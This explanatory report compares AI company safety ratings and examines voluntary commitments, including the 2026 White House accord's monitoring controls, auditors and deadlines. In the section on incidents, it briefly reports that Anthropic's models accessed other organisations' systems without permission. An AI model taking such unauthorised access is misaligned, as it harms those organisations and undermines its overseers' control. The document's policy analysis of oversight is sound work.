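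Meta's standing also depends on what the raters measure. Its score of 67% in the rubric study included several points for belonging to industry groups and working on society's greatest challenges.

The forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* reproduces IEEE Spectrum's account of the institute's 2024 Safety Index, which gave Anthropic a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind D+ or lower, and Meta an F. The institute gave these grades at about the time the rubric study's evidence ends. Meta can hardly have changed much between the two assessments, so the gap between its scores must come from the standards.

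Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta has since risen from sixth place to fourth in the latest Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework and a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks, but still gave it an F for existential safety. The institute also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops someone from speaking badly of the company. The White House commitments don't cover how a company treats its critics, so this couldn't have lowered Meta's score in the rubric study.

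SaferAI rates Meta much higher, placing it third among the signatories and one percentage point above Google. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest score of the twelve companies. Meta's framework describes specific disasters, such as a fully automated attack on a well-defended corporate network, and the steps that could lead to them. Google's framework has more phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", which score lower because they leave the company free to do nothing. Meta scored only 15% on governance, and Google scored 11%.

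The Safety Index panel graded the same kind of document using SaferAI's indicators and gave Google a C and Meta a C-. Google had expanded its framework in the meantime, which may explain the change in order. If it doesn't, a different group of scorers could still have reversed a difference of one percentage point.

Meta's score in the Transparency Index fell by 29 points, or about half, between 2024 and 2025. Among the six companies that all three editions cover, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025. The 2025 edition scored Llama 4, which Meta released after the rubric study's cut-off. Wang and colleagues gave Meta five of seven points for its reports on an earlier model, and that score may be out of date.

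### Keeping promises and managing severe risks

Anthropic earned 80% in the rubric study, 34% from SaferAI and a D+ for existential safety in the Safety Index. These results can all be right, because the White House asked for much less than the other raters do.

Under the White House commitments, companies must test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results as far as they can responsibly publish them, but no result obliges them to hold a model back. A company could find that its new model can help someone with no training make a dangerous pathogen, report this, release the model anyway, and still earn its points for red-teaming and reporting.

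SaferAI's criteria are mostly about what comes next, and a company has to decide it in advance:

1. It should state the greatest risk it will accept, such as the chance of an attack that kills a given number of people.
2. It should choose measurable warning signs, such as a score on a test of biological knowledge, and set a level at which it must act.
3. It should specify how well its safeguards have to work once a model reaches that level, and explain why this would keep the risk acceptable.
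4. If it can't make the safeguards work that well, it should pause development or release until it can.

Companies are weakest at the first step of this chain, defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% on this step because the frameworks relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a way to measure them. If a company hasn't said how much risk is too much, an outsider can't tell whether its safeguards are good enough.

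SaferAI's scale is also harder. A company that combined the best practice of all twelve companies on every criterion would score 51% with SaferAI. The same calculation gives 97% for the rubric study, where the only point that no signatory earned was the one for helping citizens understand AI. As a share of these combined scores, Anthropic's 80% in the rubric study becomes about 83%, and its 34% with SaferAI becomes 67%. The harder scale therefore explains much of the gap between Anthropic's two scores, but not all of it.

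The same pattern appears within the Safety Index. The three leading companies got between B- and B+ for information sharing, which is largely about disclosure and joining voluntary schemes, but D+, D+ and D for existential safety. The panel called the industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate".

Some companies also dispute which risks deserve preparation. Cohere, which has SaferAI's lowest score at 8%, left nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI out of its framework. It argued that research on these dangers was too immature and lacked clear accounts of how the harm would happen. If Cohere is right, part of its low score reflects a disagreement with SaferAI rather than carelessness. SaferAI answers that some of these harms could be irreversible, so better evidence might come too late to prevent them.

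### Criticisms of company ratings

All of these raters depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It decided not to grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough. Wang and colleagues did score weight security, and gave most of the companies zero. Leaving it out is fairer to companies that keep quiet for good reasons, but the grade then omits one of the most important protections.

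A survey helps a little, since it lets companies supply information they haven't published. But the institute can't check the answers and has to assume they are true. Only five of the nine companies replied to the latest survey.

Stelling and colleagues defend relying on public documents by arguing that companies should document these practices publicly. They say a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management, whatever the company does in private. They admit that a company can also write a good framework and ignore it. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The Safety Index concludes that companies' stated commitments don't reliably indicate their safety practice, which is a fairly serious objection to scoring companies on their frameworks alone.

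Raters can also reward companies for describing their practices more fully. In 2023, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared companies' safety policies with practices recommended by the British government. They gave Amazon 58% and noted that its response was short and less detailed than others. Amazon lost marks for practices it didn't mention but may have followed. The researchers called their work a rapid review and invited criticism of it.

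Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the scorers did considerably better. Anthropic was an exception, coming second among the signatories without writing a report. SaferAI used to read everything a company had published but switched to reading only frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and might have scored higher for that reason alone.

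Every total also depends on a choice of weights. SaferAI weighted each criterion by how much it thought that criterion mattered. The Transparency Index gives each of its 100 indicators one point, so disclosing water use counts as much as disclosing measures against model theft. The Future of Life Institute lets its seven experts choose the weights because it believes they can judge what is most important, though it acknowledges that this makes grades less consistent. It also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the experts disagreed or recalculate the result with other weights.

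SaferAI's ratings are easier to check because Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. A company or reader who disagrees can point to the exact judgment. But one researcher scored each criterion and two others reviewed the results, so the ratings have no agreement rate between independent scorers like the one in the rubric study.

Some raters have connections to the companies or views about what companies should support. SaferAI disclosed that it helped G42, a technology company, write the framework that SaferAI ranked third of twelve. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the Transparency Index scores, and Bommasani reviewed his contributions. Two of the Safety Index's 37 indicators measure whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence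 until scientists agree it is safe, though a careful company might reasonably decline to do either.

Comparing editions is also risky. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell by 17 points in a year, to 41. The team had changed the indicators and made several harder, so companies could lose points without disclosing any less. But some did disclose less, including on subjects where they had earlier published figures. SaferAI, which introduced its ratings as marks out of five in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, has since changed its scale.

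These ratings also do not certify that a particular model is safe to use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned readers. The raters mostly hope to change what companies do by making gaps visible and giving regulators and campaigners something to cite. Wang and colleagues cite research by Kogen, who found that the results of an older index of technology companies, run by Ranking Digital Rights, were useful to social movements.

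The clearest evidence that ratings affect AI companies comes from the 2024 Transparency Index. Its organisers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. That is a large increase in disclosure within a few months, though it doesn't show that the companies changed anything else.

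## What the study asked of future commitments, and how later ones measure up

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future voluntary commitments, each addressing a problem they encountered while scoring the 2023 ones.

Wang and colleagues want future commitments to be worded precisely, stating the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. The 2023 text did not do this, and they name its ambiguity as a main cause of the disagreements between their two scorers. Two scorers would seldom disagree, for example, about whether a company had kept a bug bounty commitment to pay outsiders, from a given date, for reports of unsafe behaviour in its most capable public model.

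Wang and colleagues say the White House could fix the goal and leave the method open, with the details in an appendix to keep the main text readable. This is their answer to the usual defence of loose wording, that companies need room to find their own methods. Companies may be less willing to sign a text this specific, though.

Wang and colleagues also want commitments to fit each company's role. The 2023 commitment to protect model weights covered even Palantir. They propose separate duties either for each company or for each layer of the supply chain, with a list of the companies in each layer. A scorer could then leave out questions that don't apply instead of awarding default points for them.

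Their last recommendation is public verification, for example through a report that each company publishes six months after signing, describing what it did for each commitment. The report should also help show what the company changed because of the commitments, since a score can't show whether a practice is new. On that schedule, the first seven companies would have reported in January 2024 and the next eight in March. Apple's report would have been due in January 2025, just after the scorers' cut-off.

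A standard format would help too, because companies already describe their own progress in ways that suit them. Eight of the sixteen had publicly described how they were meeting the commitments, and the scorers sometimes disagreed. Meta, for instance, claimed that it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the scorers counted that material only as public reporting.

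Wang and colleagues think other companies could copy Anthropic's page on its commitments, but they don't treat the page as proof that Anthropic kept them. A six-month report wouldn't be proof either if nobody outside the company could check it.

### The 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse

Image-based sexual abuse includes making or sharing intimate pictures of people without their consent, and AI has made such pictures much easier to fake. In May 2024 the White House (2024) called on payment processors, app stores, cloud providers and search engines, among others, to act against this abuse. Several companies responded with voluntary commitments. The White House (2024) announced them that September and said they built on the 2023 commitments.

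The duties differed by company:

| Company or group | What it agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI | Source training data responsibly; stress-test models; remove nude images from training data where appropriate |
| Common Crawl | Source data responsibly |
| Cash App, Square | Curb payments to businesses involved in the abuse |
| Google | Adjust search results to combat non-consensual images |
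| GitHub, Meta, Microsoft | Remove abusive content; strengthen internal reporting systems |
| Center for Democracy and Technology, Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, National Network to End Domestic Violence | Help monitor the results |

Infosecurity Magazine's *White House to Tackle AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Images* lists the six organisations that made the promise about data. One of them, Common Crawl, collects web pages that developers use to train models. Fortune (2024) doesn't name it among the companies that promised stress-testing, which makes sense for an organisation that supplies data. The 19th (2024) reports the two payment firms' promises, and Washington Technology's *White House leads public-private commitment to curb AI-based sexually abusive material* (2024) describes those of the platforms and the monitoring groups.

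Microsoft appears twice because it both builds models and runs services on which people share images. This is close to what Wang and colleagues recommended. They write that the 2024 commitments adopt some of their advice, citing the different duties Meta and Microsoft took on to match their different platforms.

The commitments don't perfectly match the companies' products. Anthropic and Cohere agreed to remove nude images from training data, although neither company's flagship model made images at the time. Stability AI, best known for its image generator, is not among the five developers that made that promise.

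The wording is also still loose. The developers promised to remove nude images only "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". An exception is reasonable, since a company that trains a filter to detect nudity needs examples of it. But a scorer who found nude images in a training set couldn't tell from this wording whether the company had broken its promise.

Common Crawl's archive is public, but AI developers rarely let scorers or other outsiders inspect their training data. The three monitoring groups can more easily check whether a search engine still returns abusive images than whether OpenAI removed such images before training.

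Another group of companies signed a separate set of principles on the same subject that month. According to the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), the signatories included the dating companies Bumble and Match Group, the AI platform Hugging Face, TikTok, and Aylo, which owns Pornhub. These principles were a general guide for the industry, so they had less of the tailoring that Wang and colleagues liked in the White House commitments.

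### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". All the companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. The other eleven 2023 signatories, including Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign the accord.

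It has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

1. Each company will set up "robust internal controls" to monitor its models during training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
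2. It will "empower" an internal team to make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. It will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the controls work.
4. It will designate an independent committee of its board to oversee all this, receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, as Infosecurity Magazine reports.

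The accord fits its signatories better than the 2023 commitments fit theirs. All six develop models, so a scorer would rarely need to give default points. The accord also provides for an outside check, which the 2023 commitments lacked, but each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor doesn't need a government licence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, fairly asks who audits the auditors, although her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from some possible answers.

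Signing the accord may have required little change. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that several of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to use independent evaluators. Giving them a point for hiring one would therefore show little about the accord's effect.

### The December deadlines

The original accord had no dates. On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies to set some. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took xAI's place. The White House issued a statement afterwards, which is carried in a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

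By 31 December 2026, the companies agreed to:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety;
- announce a process for putting internal controls in place.

They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance with the accord.

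Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The meeting also makes the agreement easier to score. "Hire an external auditor by 31 December" names an action and a date, which makes it more precise than almost anything in the 2023 commitments.

The deadlines mostly cover setup. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the companies have no deadline for completing an audit or fully implementing the safeguards. A company could therefore meet every deadline even if its auditor had barely started work. Faisal adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must monitor.

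The reported statement also has no plan for publishing the auditors' findings. The January board review, which covers compliance about four months after signing, is close to the six-month report that Wang and colleagues wanted, but it is for the company's own directors. Publishing a summary would meet much of the recommendation.

The administration has kept related work private before. In August 2026 it reviewed a model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it would not release the document. The task force must produce a report within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). That report is due around the start of February 2027, but it will cover the risks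 and opportunities of AI in general.

### Trial indicators for the accord

The rubric study's method can be applied to the accord by turning each duty into one or more yes-or-no questions. The table gives three example questions for each layer, including the steps the companies agreed to in December. Nobody has scored the companies on these questions.

| Layer | Trial indicator | Could public evidence settle it? |
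|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company has announced a process for its controls | Yes |
| Internal controls | The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks in training and deployment | Partly, from safety frameworks and model reports |
| Internal controls | The controls stop models from accessing systems in unintended ways | No, although an incident could show that they failed |
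| Internal team | The company has named a team responsible for checking the controls | Yes |
| Internal team | The team has enough authority to act on what it finds | Partly, if the company publishes its rules |
| Internal team | The team gets problems fixed | No |
| External auditor | The company has hired an auditor and named it | Yes |
| External auditor | The auditor is independent | Partly, if their other business dealings are public |
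| External auditor | The auditor found that the controls work | Only if someone publishes the findings |
| Board committee | The company has designated a committee of independent directors | Yes |
| Board committee | The committee has met to review compliance | Yes, if the company announces the meeting |
| Board committee | The committee gets problems fixed | No |

A company could earn five of these twelve points with a few short announcements. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia may not need a new announcement for the board committee, because they are listed companies and already publish who sits on their committees. But those five points would show only that the company had set up a process, appointed people and held a meeting. Whether the controls work matters much more, and outsiders can't tell without the audit results.

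The question about a team's authority would probably cause the same trouble as the earlier one on trust and safety teams, because the White House used the word "empower" in both texts.

Incidents are harder to score. Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. If scorers deducted points for such incidents, a company that looked for and reported them could score lower than one that kept quiet. The rubric study avoided this problem by not deducting points for conduct that went against a commitment, but under that rule a company could earn full marks for its controls soon after they failed. It might be better to give a point for disclosing incidents promptly and explaining what the company changed afterwards.

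### Enforcement without a stated penalty

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open the possibility that lawmakers will one day turn its steps into law.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use existing law to act against a company that broke its public promises. US law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC can treat a false public claim as deception if it would matter to a customer's decision. Cato favors this approach because it leaves companies free to adapt their controls as the technology changes. It also argues that audit records could help a court decide whether a later harm came from negligence or from a risk nobody had foreseen.

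The argument is strongest for the most precise promises. If a company said it had hired an auditor and it hadn't, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. Proving that a company's controls weren't "robust" would be much harder, for the same reason that scoring them would be hard. How firm the promise is remains in some doubt. Eastland notes that the accord says companies "should" put the four layers in place, though the version quoted in The Western Journal also says the companies "are committed to doing this".

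The FTC would also need to find out that a company had broken its promise, which is hard when audits are unpublished. It could act only against companies that made the promise, so a new developer that never signed could ignore the accord unless courts came to treat it as the industry's normal standard of care. Cato thinks this could happen, but slowly.

The main objection is that the accord names no penalty. Cato itself asks who would decide whether controls are robust, whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether sanctions would stop at fines. It is partly concerned for the companies, arguing that without stated limits the government could punish a developer heavily with little justification, for example by using export controls to keep its models off the market.

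Other critics worry more that a company that falls short will face no consequences. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, told the Associated Press that reducing the harms of AI would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. A stated penalty would partly address both concerns, because companies and the public would know in advance what would happen to a company that fell short.

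### Disclosure required by law

Future scorers will have more to read, whatever happens to the accord. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, its intended uses, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. These duties overlap with the 2023 commitments on red-teaming and public reporting. The law also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, so scorers would have somewhat better reason to believe what developers publish. However, developers report serious safety incidents to state officials, and a scorer who relied on public documents might never see those reports.
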